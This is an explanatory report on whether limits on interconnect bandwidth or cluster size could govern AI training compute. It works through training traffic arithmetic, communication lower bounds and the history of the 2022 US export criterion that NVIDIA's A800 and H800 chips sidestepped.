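# Limits on interconnect bandwidth and cluster size as a way to govern AI computing on any kind of chip

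## What is an interconnect, and what could a rule about it do?

An interconnect is the set of links over which computing devices exchange data. In AI computing, the devices are accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The links range from millimetres of wiring inside a chip's package to fibre-optic cables between cities. Developers train the largest models on many accelerators at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each chip soon needs results from the others to continue its work. One idea in AI governance is therefore that a government or a treaty could restrict how fast chips exchange data, or how many of them may do so, instead of restricting the chips themselves.

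What the links carry depends on whether the accelerators are training a model or running it. A model consists of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output; the largest models have trillions. In training, the accelerators run examples through the model, measure the error, and compute a small correction, called a gradient, for every parameter. They apply these corrections and repeat the process many thousands of times. A full set of gradients is about as large as the model, since there is one for each parameter. In inference, which means running a finished model, the parameters stay fixed, and users send and receive only tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.

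*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases its proposal for network limits on the difference in size between the gradients produced in training and the answers produced in inference. For a model with one trillion parameters and two bytes per gradient, every training step yields 2 terabytes (TB) of gradients, while an answer of 1,000 tokens at four bytes per token is 4 kilobytes. The contrast holds only for traffic in and out of the group of accelerators that runs the model, because inference also involves heavy exchanges of intermediate results within the group.

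### From a processor core to another city

Suppose a core in NVIDIA's Rubin, a current GPU, has computed a gradient. According to NVIDIA's July 2026 account of the architecture, the chip has 224 such cores on two pieces of silicon, joined by a short high-speed link inside one package. The gradient passes through a shared cache to stacks of memory in the same package. NVIDIA now lists the rate between chip and memory at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s).

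The gradient reaches a neighbouring GPU over the scale-up network, which has the fastest links outside the package and joins the accelerators of one server or rack so closely that they work almost as one device. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, connects 72 GPUs through switches in the rack and gives each 3 TB/s, or 216 TB/s in total. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes the Helios rack, which also holds 72 GPUs and offers 260 TB/s in total. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists NVLink at 160 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU in 2016 and 600 GB/s in 2020, so the current rate is five times the 2020 rate.

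The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. A network adapter sends the gradient over cable or fibre, through one or more layers of switches, to an adapter in another rack. A Rubin GPU has 0.45 TB/s of bandwidth on this network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data centre near Atlanta designed so that two layers of Ethernet switches can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each.

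The last stretch leads to another building or another region. Microsoft has a dedicated optical network between its Atlanta site and one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Light in fibre needs more than 5 milliseconds to travel that distance, whatever the capacity of the cable. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, or 2,000 to 6,000 TB/s, which tens of thousands of GPUs have to share. Meta also reports a typical oversubscription of about 4.5 to 1 where traffic leaves the local networks, so the machines below that point could together send 4.5 times what the links above it can carry. If GPUs with Microsoft's 800 Gb/s adapters all sent data through such a bottleneck at once, each would have about 180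 Gb/s.

The table shows how long a single accelerator would need to send 1 TB at each level. Real training jobs spread the gradients over many accelerators, which shortens all the times.

| Level | Example | Rate per accelerator | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the package | Rubin GPU and its memory | 19.2 TB/s | 0.05 seconds |
| Scale-up network | NVLink in a rack of 72 | 1.5 TB/s each way | 0.7 seconds |
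| Scale-out network | Rubin's network connection | 0.225 TB/s each way | 4.4 seconds |
| Link to another site | 800 Gb/s adapter, 4.5 to 1 oversubscription | about 0.022 TB/s each way | 45 seconds |

Each step outwards costs roughly a factor of ten. A rule about interconnects therefore has to specify the level that it covers.

### Bits, bytes and directions

The table halves two of NVIDIA's numbers because NVIDIA adds outgoing and incoming data together. Network engineers usually quote one direction only. They also count in bits (b), while chip designers count in bytes (B) of eight bits each. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists Rubin's network adapters at 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, which equals 0.2 TB/s in one direction, or 0.4 TB/s for both directions combined. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives the rate as 1.6 TB/s, which is eight times too high.

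Such slips would matter in a legal threshold. The US export rule of October 2022 set its threshold at 600 GB/s of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", excluding links to memory (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). That is 300 GB/s each way, which a network engineer would call 2.4 Tb/s. AMD now offers up to 2.4 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth per GPU, so that connection alone would reach the threshold, even without counting the much faster scale-up links.

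Published rates also change. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in early September 2026 NVIDIA cut Rubin's listed memory rate from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and its NVLink rate from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, without an announcement. NVIDIA's July article still has the old figures. The listed scale-out rate rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s. NVIDIA has given no reason, but the increase would match the company now also counting an 800 Gb/s network processor that four GPUs share. A regulator that relied on data sheets would need to define what counts as a port, and would probably need to measure the rates itself.

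### How developers divide the work

No single accelerator can hold a frontier model, let alone train it in a reasonable time, so developers split the work across many accelerators, usually in several ways at once. How they split it determines which links carry most of the data.

- In data parallelism, copies of the model process different data and then combine their gradients, so each step ends with an exchange about as large as the model.
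- Tensor parallelism divides the individual matrix multiplications among accelerators, which then have to swap partial results continually.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a run of consecutive layers of the model; it passes its output to the next accelerator, as on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and route each token to a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, and the tokens travel.

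AMD explains that tensor parallelism belongs on the scale-up network because the chips exchange data continuously, so one weak link slows the entire group. Gradients from data parallelism come in bursts and can cross the slower scale-out network, provided they arrive before the accelerators run out of other work. Data parallelism is therefore the natural way to join distant groups of chips and to get around a limit on the links between them.

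### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a cap built into the chip. A government sets a maximum data rate for each accelerator, and manufacturers design to it, as the 2022 US criterion pushed them to do for the Chinese market. Nobody has to inspect a data centre afterwards. But a hospital with eight chips gets the same slow links as a developer with 80,000. The cap also has to cover every connection out of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data blocked on the direct links could be routed through the server's ordinary processor, and NVIDIA lists NVLink-C2C, which connects that processor to Rubin GPUs, at 1,800 GB/s.

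A limit at the edge of a pod is less blunt. A pod is a group of accelerators, joined by fast links, that the rule treats as one unit. Only the links that leave the pod are slow. In one version, called the fixed set, the manufacturer decides in advance which chips belong together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that restrictions at the scale of roughly a hundred chips could be effective. Its goal is to make large training runs take about 100 times longer than with fast links.

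A simulation by AMD gives a rough idea of how slow the edge would have to be. AMD modelled the training of a very large mixture-of-experts model on 8,000 GPUs, with either two or three 800 Gb/s network adapters per GPU. The third adapter shortened training by up to 13%. If training time divides neatly into computing and waiting for the network, waiting took up about 39% of the two-adapter run. To make that run 100 times longer, a regulator would have to cut the rate about 250-fold, from 1.6 Tb/s to about 6 Gb/s per accelerator. This figure is rough because it relies on a vendor's model and assumes that the developer keeps training in the same way, even though the limit would give it a strong reason to change.

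A cluster-size cap restricts how many accelerators, or how much computing power, an operator may join together, regardless of how fast the links between them are. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, in which each chip carries a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A chip accepts only as many partners as its current cap allows, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can change the cap. Caps can be set in different units. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce international AI agreements, mentions total operations, operations per second and total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules.

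Metering and reporting let an inspector see what the machines are doing without slowing the links. A chip could count its own clock cycles and sign the count with a secret key, so that the owner could not alter it unnoticed. Switches could also provide evidence, because frontier training uses many accelerators at steadily high utilisation and produces traffic patterns that reveal the kind of parallelism. O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to disguise a job by adding meaningless computation or to spread it over several data centres. An operator could also report honestly on half the machines and omit the rest, so O'Gara and colleagues want proof of which chips are connected as well as any count of what the chips compute.

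Counting the chips in a cluster is harder than slowing a link. A switch or an adapter receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, so it can hold a cable to a set speed but can't detect whether the cluster has 100 chips or 100,000. Management software covers the whole cluster, but the operator runs that software and might easily tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues propose that accelerators encrypt everything they send, so that whoever issues the keys controls how many chips can decrypt each other's data. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its link to the server's processor, and it would probably need more for NVLink. Even then, an evader could compromise just a few devices and use them to pass averaged gradients between nominally separate clusters.

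### The claim in two parts

All of this describes digital chips connected by electrical or optical cables. Some engineers are building processors that compute with analog electronics or with light, and a rule written for today's GPUs might not cover them. Two claims make rules about the network look like a possible remedy.

One claim is that large training runs need fast links whatever the chips are made of. The argument is that the number of gradients depends on the model and the training method, not on the processor's physics. But that number determines only how much data exists, not how much of it has to travel between devices. A device that did the work of a thousand GPUs would keep most of the traffic inside itself. O'Gara and colleagues also qualify their version of the claim by describing fast links as essential "based on current training techniques". They say decentralised training,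 in which distant groups of chips need to communicate much less, could be a bigger challenge to cluster limits than the other ways around them.

The other claim is that a regulator can control those links whatever the chips are made of. This requires traffic to pass through something that an inspector can find and an evader cannot easily replace, such as a port, an adapter or a switch. The proposals above also assume digital electronics at the end of each link, since identity checks, keys and signed meter readings all depend on them. Either claim could fail without the other. An optical processor might need as much traffic as a GPU but offer no convenient place to measure it, or a regulator might gain full control of links that training no longer needs.

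## Does the data traffic of training depend on what the chips are made of?

The number of gradients does not depend on a processor's substrate, the physical means by which it computes (digital electronics, analog electronics or light). The relevant quantity for a rule about interconnects is the rate at which gradients have to leave the pod. For pods that use data parallelism, a few lines of algebra give this rate.

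### Data parallelism between pods

Suppose that each pod holds a full copy of a model with N parameters and processes T tokens in every training step. In a dense model, the forward pass uses every parameter for every token, which requires one multiplication and one addition each time. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes twice as many operations. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) explains that this is because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. The total is six operations per parameter per token, or 6NT per step, which takes 6NT/C seconds on a pod with a useful speed of C operations per second.

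In that time the pod has to send N gradients of b bytes each and receive N combined gradients in return. The required rate in each direction is therefore:

bN ÷ (6NT/C) = bC/(6T)

N has dropped out. A larger model has more gradients to send, but the pod also takes proportionally longer to compute them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives realistic numbers from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100 chips. Each pod processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, so T is 131,072. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations per second, C is 5.1 × 10¹⁶. With two bytes per gradient, the formula gives about 130 GB/s each way. Dividing the 812 GB of gradients by the 6.2 seconds each step takes gives the same result.

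Spread over 128 chips, this is about 8 Gb/s per chip, or 1% of the capacity of one 800 Gb/s network adapter. A limit meant to obstruct data parallelism therefore has to be far below the speeds data centres use today.

A pod ten times as fast would need 1,300 GB/s, unless it also processed more tokens per step. This is true whether the speed comes from more chips, better chips or an optical processor, because all three enter the formula through C.

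The figure of 130 GB/s applies if a server or a switch in the network adds up the gradients. If the pods have to do this themselves, the traffic roughly doubles, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove. Suppose k pods each hold one number and all need the total. At least k − 1 messages must pass before any pod can have the total, and then each of the other k − 1 pods needs at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(k − 1) messages, or nearly two per pod for every gradient.

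*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, derives the same relation for Google's TPU v5p accelerators. For the network to keep up, a pod must process about 71,000 tokens per step, which is the ratio of a chip's speed (4.46 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) to its share of the data-centre network's bandwidth (6.25 GB/s). The formula above would give about 24,000. The textbook's number is three times higher because it includes the doubling just described and assumes that the exchange can overlap only with the backward pass, which is two thirds of the computation. Neither result depends on the size of the model.

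Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth. Each token uses only some of the parameters, but over a whole step the pod produces gradients for all of them. If each token uses one eighth of the parameters, the computing falls to one eighth while the volume of gradients stays the same, so the pod in the example would need about 1,000 GB/s.

### The critical batch size

The developer can reduce the traffic by raising T, so that each pod processes more tokens between exchanges, but only up to a point. T is the pod's share of the batch, which is all the tokens that the pods together process in one step. The gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample of the training data. A larger sample improves the estimate until it is good enough, and after that most of the extra tokens are wasted. Researchers call the batch size at which this happens the critical batch size.

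In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt, for how the progress made in one training step depends on batch size. If B is the batch size and B* the critical batch size, one step achieves 1/(1 + B*/B) of the progress that an infinitely large batch would allow. At the critical size, this fraction is half, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch ten times larger, the run takes 1.1 times the minimum. That is 45% fewer steps than at the critical size, but the run processes 5.5 times as many tokens.

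This sets a minimum training time when a limit applies. Each step requires the pod to send bN bytes, so under a cap of W bytes per second, a run with a full copy of the model in each pod takes at least bN/W seconds times the minimum number of steps. Using more chips or faster ones cannot reduce this minimum. The delay from a fixed cap depends on the size of the model, N, even though the rate that keeps a pod busy does not.

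The critical batch size sets a practical limit on how large a batch can be. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of model size and data separately and found that this limit depends mainly on D, the number of tokens in the whole training run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their law as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, while Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a coefficient of 17.75. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the law gives 21 to 27 million tokens. Epoch AI puts the Llama run at around 16,000 GPUs, which would be 125 pods and a batch of 16 million tokens, so Meta may not have had much room to increase the batch size.

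The exponent of 0.47 means batches grow more slowly than training runs. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, so ten times the tokens come with ten times the parameters and a hundred times the computing. The critical batch size, however, only triples. To finish in the same time, the cluster has to complete 3.4 times as many steps, with ten times as many gradients in each, so the data rate each pod needs rises about 34-fold.

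Later experiments also suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, but they leave its exact value open. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the effect of batch size on the number of training steps depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), training on 10.4 billion tokens reached nearly the same loss, or average prediction error, with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The largest is about twice the critical size that Zhang's law predicts for that amount of data. A different training algorithm or a looser tolerance could explain the difference.

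The critical batch size also rises during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. When they started with small batches and enlarged them during training, the smaller model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. A data-parallel run on the same chips would then need 43% fewer exchanges. But *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points out that the batch size that produces the best final model is a separate quantity. A developer who prefers it to the critical size may end up with smaller batches and more traffic.

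None of this depends on the processor, because the noise in a gradient comes from sampling the data. However, an analog processor would add some noise of its own, which could change the useful batch size.

### Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

In the other kinds of parallelism, chips exchange activations instead of gradients. Activations are the d numbers that represent each token between layers, so the traffic grows with the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384.

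Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a formula for each method. In the table, B is the batch size in tokens, L is the number of blocks of layers in the model, and k is the number of parts into which the method divides the work. The example model has 100 blocks, a d of 12,288 and 121 billion parameters. The cluster trains it on 4.2 million tokens per step at two bytes per number, and divides the work as Epoch AI reports for Falcon-180B: 64 parts for data parallelism, 8 for tensor parallelism and 8 for pipeline parallelism. The last row assumes a mixture-of-experts version with 8 groups of experts and one expert per token.

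| Method | What travels | Numbers received per step, whole cluster | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | 2N(k − 1) | 30 TB |
| Tensor | Partial results within a block | 4BLd(k − 1) | 290 TB |
| Pipeline | Activations between stages | 2Bd(k − 1) | 1.4 TB |
| Expert | Activations on the way to experts | 2Bd(L − 1)(k − 1)/k | 18 TB |

The tensor formula holds when the developer cuts the weight matrices in one direction. For large k, cutting them in both directions requires less traffic, which then grows only with the square root of k.

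Tensor parallelism moves about ten times as much data as data parallelism in this example. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on TPU v5p chips, tensor parallelism stops being efficient for most models when they are split into more than 8 to 16 parts. This limit depends on the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed. Numerical precision doesn't affect it, because a chip that calculates with 8 bits instead of 16 works twice as fast but sends numbers half the size. Precision also cancels out of bC/(6T) if the gradients shrink to 8 bits too.

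Expert parallelism can also create heavy traffic, especially when each token goes to several experts. This may partly explain why AMD's simulated run of a mixture-of-experts model waited so long for the network at 1.6 Tb/s per GPU.

Pipeline parallelism is the hardest case for a bandwidth limit at the edge of a pod. If two pods each hold half of the Llama model, the only data they exchange are the activations at the split and the corresponding gradients on the way back. At the same computing speed as before, this takes about 1.4 GB/s each way, roughly a hundredth of the rate for data parallelism.

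Two pods are not enough for a frontier run, but a developer can combine the methods. If ten pods together hold one copy of the model, each pod exchanges only a tenth of the gradients with its counterparts in other groups of ten, which takes 13 GB/s. Passing activations between neighbouring pods takes about 14 GB/s more. The total of 27 GB/s is about a fifth of the original 130 GB/s, and the training algorithm is unchanged. Ten pods is close to the best choice here, because longer pipelines add more activation traffic than they save in gradient traffic.

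Pipelining leaves some stages idle while the first tokens move through the pipeline. Developers cut the batch into m small portions to keep all stages busy. With k stages, the idle share of the time is then (k − 1)/(k − 1 + m), or 18% for 10 stages and 40 portions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time but needs about twice the memory.

### A lower bound for matrix multiplication

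Dividing the work better might reduce the traffic further, but only down to a mathematical minimum. Most of the computing in training is matrix multiplication, which requires moving at least a certain amount of data. According to *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (2022), Hong and Kung found the original lower bound in 1981 for a single processor with a small memory. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin gave a geometric proof in 2004 and extended the bound to many processors.

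Take two matrices with n rows and n columns, and let P processors share the multiplication equally. Each processor has a local memory for M numbers. Then each must send or receive at least about

n³/(2√2 · P · √M) − M

numbers. The proof works out how much a processor can do before it needs new data. To multiply the matrices, the processors have to form n³ products, each from one entry of the first matrix and one of the second, and add every product to an entry of the result. Picture the products as small cubes that fill a large cube of side n. Any group of small cubes casts shadows on three faces of the large cube, and the shadows show which entries of the two matrices and of the result the group involves. By a theorem of Loomis and Whitney, a group with shadows of sizes x, y and z contains at most √(xyz) cubes.

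A processor's work can be split into phases, with M numbers sent or received in each. In one phase the processor can use at most 2M entries of each matrix, because M fit in its memory and M cross the link, so it can form at most √(2M · 2M · 2M), or 2√2 · M√M, products. Dividing its share of the work, n³/P products, by this maximum gives the number of phases, and multiplying by M gives the bound. The subtracted M allows for an incomplete last phase.

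Later work raised the constant from 1/(2√2), about 0.35, to 2 and found algorithms that reach this value, so no further improvement is possible.

Data parallelism is a special case of such a multiplication. The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two matrices, and each of its entries is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. When the tokens are split across pods, each pod computes only part of each sum, so the pods have to exchange data to add the parts together.

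The formula does not include the substrate. A device may multiply two numbers with a transistor circuit, an electric current or a beam of light, but both numbers still have to be in the device. The substrate matters indirectly, through four quantities. Local memory and the number of devices are in the formula. Precision and speed are needed to convert its result into a data rate, because precision determines how many bytes each number takes and speed determines how soon the data have to arrive.

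Quadrupling local memory halves the main term of the bound on traffic, and with enough memory the bound drops below zero and no longer restricts anything. Another minimum then applies, however large the memories are. *Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed-Memory Computations* (2013) puts it at the order of n²/P^(2/3) numbers for at least one of the P processors, provided they do not start with copies of each other's data. If 8 devices replaced 8,000, each would do 1,000 times the work but would need to move only about 100 times the data. The minimum for the whole system would therefore fall to a tenth, and with a single device it would be zero.

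The bounds also assume that the processors multiply matrices in the standard way. Faster methods, such as Strassen's, need fewer than n³ products, and *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds* (2012) refers to separate work on how much communication they require.

### How large a training run can the links support?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation of training on NVIDIA hardware. For a training run of a given size, their program searches all the ways of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They define the limit of efficient training as the point where GPU utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

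For dense models on H100 chips, that limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, several hundred times the largest training run known in 2024. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100 computes about three times as fast but has only twice the network bandwidth. Faster processors made of any material would have the same problem if their network bandwidth did not increase in proportion to their speed.

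In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers, as long as the model's weights sit in ordinary memory outside the processor. Halving the bandwidth would shrink that run by a factor of 16. They warn that such estimates may be off by an order of magnitude or two.

Beyond the limit, training becomes inefficient but remains possible. They estimate that utilisation then typically falls with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of GPUs. In the worse case, the cube root, a thousand times as many GPUs would run at a tenth of the efficiency and still do a hundred times the work. A bandwidth limit therefore makes large runs expensive, but a developer with enough chips can still carry them out.

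Latency, the delay before any data arrive, is a harder barrier. A token has to pass through a model's L blocks one after another, and each block requires two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. If each multiplication takes at least t seconds, a training step lasts at least 4Lt seconds, no matter how many chips take part. Epoch AI calculates that, with 120 blocks, a batch of 4 million tokens and a t of 9 microseconds, the largest dense model anyone could train in three months would have about 400 trillion parameters and take 2 × 10³¹ operations to train.

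What the chips are made of does matter here. About half of the 9 microseconds is the minimum time an A100 takes for a multiplication, however small, and much of that is overhead from software and memory access. Another kind of processor might have less overhead. If all delays fell to a tenth, the barrier would be a hundred times higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is about the most that present technology allows.

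Latency does little to stop distant data centres from training a model together, because data parallelism incurs the network delay only twice per step. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel between Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which hardly matters in a step of 6 seconds.

Local memory is as important as the theory suggests. NVIDIA also sells the H100 in a configuration with 4.5 times the bandwidth between servers. In the simplified formula, this lets a developer spread each copy of the model over about 20 times as many GPUs. The weights then fit into the small, fast memory on the chips, and the bandwidth limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ operations, so latency becomes the tighter limit. A processor that stored the weights where it computes with them could gain a similar advantage without faster links.

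The estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ operations was due for revision when it appeared, because Zhang and colleagues had published their law for the critical batch size a few days earlier. The simulation had assumed that batch size grows with the sixth root of the computing in a run. Using the new law, Epoch AI calculated that efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, more than a hundred times the original estimate. A still steeper law from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would give 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The later experiments on batch size make 3 × 10³⁰ more plausible than the original estimate, although nobody has tested any of these laws at such a scale. The revision came entirely from a finding about the statistics of training and involved no change to the chips or links.

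### What a new kind of chip would change

The number of gradients, the number of steps in a run and the number of activations per token are the same whatever the chips are made of. But the devices determine how much of the data has to cross a link and how fast.

The Llama example has 125 pods of H100s and processes 16 million tokens per step. If a developer replaced every H100 with a processor ten times as fast and kept the batch size, training would finish in a tenth of the time, and each pod would need 1,300 GB/s instead of 130. If the developer kept the old training time instead, a tenth of the pods would be enough. Each pod would process ten times as many tokens per step, so steps would take as long as before and each pod would still need 130 GB/s, but the cluster's total traffic would fall to a tenth. If one pod could do the work of all 125, no gradients would have to leave it.

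The claim that large training runs need fast links, whatever the chips are made of, is true only of runs too large for one pod. A rule that defines a pod by its number of chips would become less effective as chips became more powerful, even if every link stayed within the speed limit.

The claim also depends on the algorithm. The lower bound applies to a given multiplication, so developers can still combine gradients less often than after every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an experiment with a model of 150 million parameters in which groups of chips exchanged results only once every 500 steps and did about as well as with standard data parallelism. That is a far bigger reduction than the fivefold one from pipelining, and it needs no new hardware. The method is not yet proven at the frontier. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training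 over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as Grok 4.

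## What did the 2022 US bandwidth criterion say, and why was it dropped?

In October 2022 the United States made interconnect speed part of the legal test for which chips needed a licence for export to China. Chip designers adapted their products to the rule, and a year later the government removed interconnect speed from the test. The episode shows how designers can respond when a government regulates interconnect one chip at a time.

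The responsible agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The government first restricted individual products. According to a timeline by Gamers Nexus, NVIDIA told investors on 31 August 2022 that the government had immediately blocked exports of its A100, then a standard GPU for AI training. The October rule replaced product names with a general description that any company's chip could match.

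### Two conditions joined by "and"

The rule added an entry numbered 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods whose export the department restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) defined the entry by two conditions:

- Chips must "have or are programmable to have an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more over all inputs and outputs. Only traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories" counts. Volatile memories lose their contents without power, and the memory stacks in a GPU's package are of this kind.
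- Chips must also have a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. Analog circuits counted too, at a nominal 8 bits.

The words "programmable to have" meant that a seller could not evade the rule by slowing a fast chip's links in software if the buyer could speed them up again. For both numbers, the Bureau used the highest value the manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure", so nobody had to measure a chip.

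A chip that met both conditions, or a computer containing such a chip, needed a licence for China, and the Bureau would normally refuse to grant one. The rule also covered some chips made abroad with US technology, so it mattered to Chinese designers who used foreign factories.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip escaped it by falling short on either one. A chip with links of 599 GB/s could have a processor of any speed, and a chip with a score of 4,799 could have links of any speed. Manufacturers could choose which to limit, and for a training chip, limiting the links was the smaller sacrifice. They could keep the same silicon and permanently disable some of the connections. To get its H100 below 4,800 instead, NVIDIA would have had to remove about 70% of the chip's computing speed.

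The bandwidth condition served to exclude chips that compute quickly but have no fast links to other chips, though the Bureau did not spell this out. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a score of about 5,300 but connects to the rest of the computer at only 64 GB/s. The joint test covered chips built for large clusters but not this card, which a rule based on computing speed alone would have covered.

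### The A800, the H800 and Biren's chip

NVIDIA responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. The table compares the versions for servers with direct links between GPUs, using NVIDIA's published specifications. The second column includes the PCIe connection to the server's processor, because the rule counted all inputs and outputs.

| Chip | NVLink rate | NVLink plus PCIe | 16-bit operations per second | Processing score | Memory and its data rate |
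|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 80 GB, 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 80 GB, 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 528 GB/s | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s |

The A100 is only just above both thresholds, so the Bureau probably set them with that chip in mind. The A800's NVLink rate was a third lower than the A100's, and the H800's was less than half the H100's. Both chips kept their full memory and their full speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The H800 was legal to sell even though it could do this arithmetic three times as fast as the A100, whose export the government had blocked.

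Chinese designers had the same option. Press reports in late 2022 said that Biren, a Shanghai company whose chips were made in Taiwan, had lowered the published transfer rate of its BR100 processor from 640 to 576 GB/s. If so, this 10% cut was enough to take the chip outside the entry's scope.

In October 2023 the Bureau added Biren and another Chinese chip designer, with their subsidiaries, to the Entity List, which restricts trade with particular organisations. Foundries have since needed a licence to send these companies the chips they make for them, and the companies can no longer avoid this requirement by changing a chip's specifications.

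### The Commerce Department's reasons

The Bureau announced the change in a press release on 17 October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives three reasons for removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion: public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security.

In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. It set the new thresholds to cover chips that had fallen below the old ones but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

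The preamble does not name these chips or include any measurements. The A800 and H800 fit the description, and the new rule covers both because their processing scores exceed the limit. Dropping the bandwidth condition made the rule stricter, because a chip that previously had to meet both the processing and bandwidth conditions to require a licence now had to meet only the processing condition.

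The public comments covered 78 topics, from compliance costs to the rules for foreign-made chips. Only a handful dealt with the technical definition in entry 3A090, mainly with how to calculate the numbers. One commenter asked how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. Another pointed out that a programmable chip has no inherent capacity for communication or calculation, since both depend on how the user configures it. A commenter also complained that the rule did not define an "operation".

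The 2022 rule's definition of bit length was ambiguous enough to change a chip's score fourfold. The rule used the longest input or output of an operation. The A100 can multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit total. At 624 trillion operations per second, its score is 4,992 using the 8-bit inputs and 19,968 using the 32-bit output. The Bureau considered publishing a practical guide, but decided to rewrite the entry to simplify the calculation.

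In reply to the comment on transfer rates, the Bureau wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the new text of 3A090 has no transfer rate. The press release clearly says the criterion is gone, so the reply looks like a drafting error.

Another entry, 3A991.p, still has a transfer-rate threshold. It covers chips with a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second *or* a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s, so slowing a fast chip's links does not remove it from the entry. But these low thresholds cover many ordinary chips, and the entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which in 2022 meant licences for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

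The 2022 test failed because it exempted any chip with slow enough links, however fast the chip could compute. The Bureau's explanation does not suggest that links are unimportant for training. The threshold was also very high compared with the traffic between pods. In the Llama 3.1 example, data parallelism between pods needed about 1 GB/s per chip each way, while a chip just under the 2022 threshold could have almost 300 GB/s each way. Slower links may have reduced performance inside a server, but they left plenty of capacity for exchanging gradients between pods. The test's failure therefore provides little evidence about how a limit a hundred times lower, set at the edge of a pod, would work.

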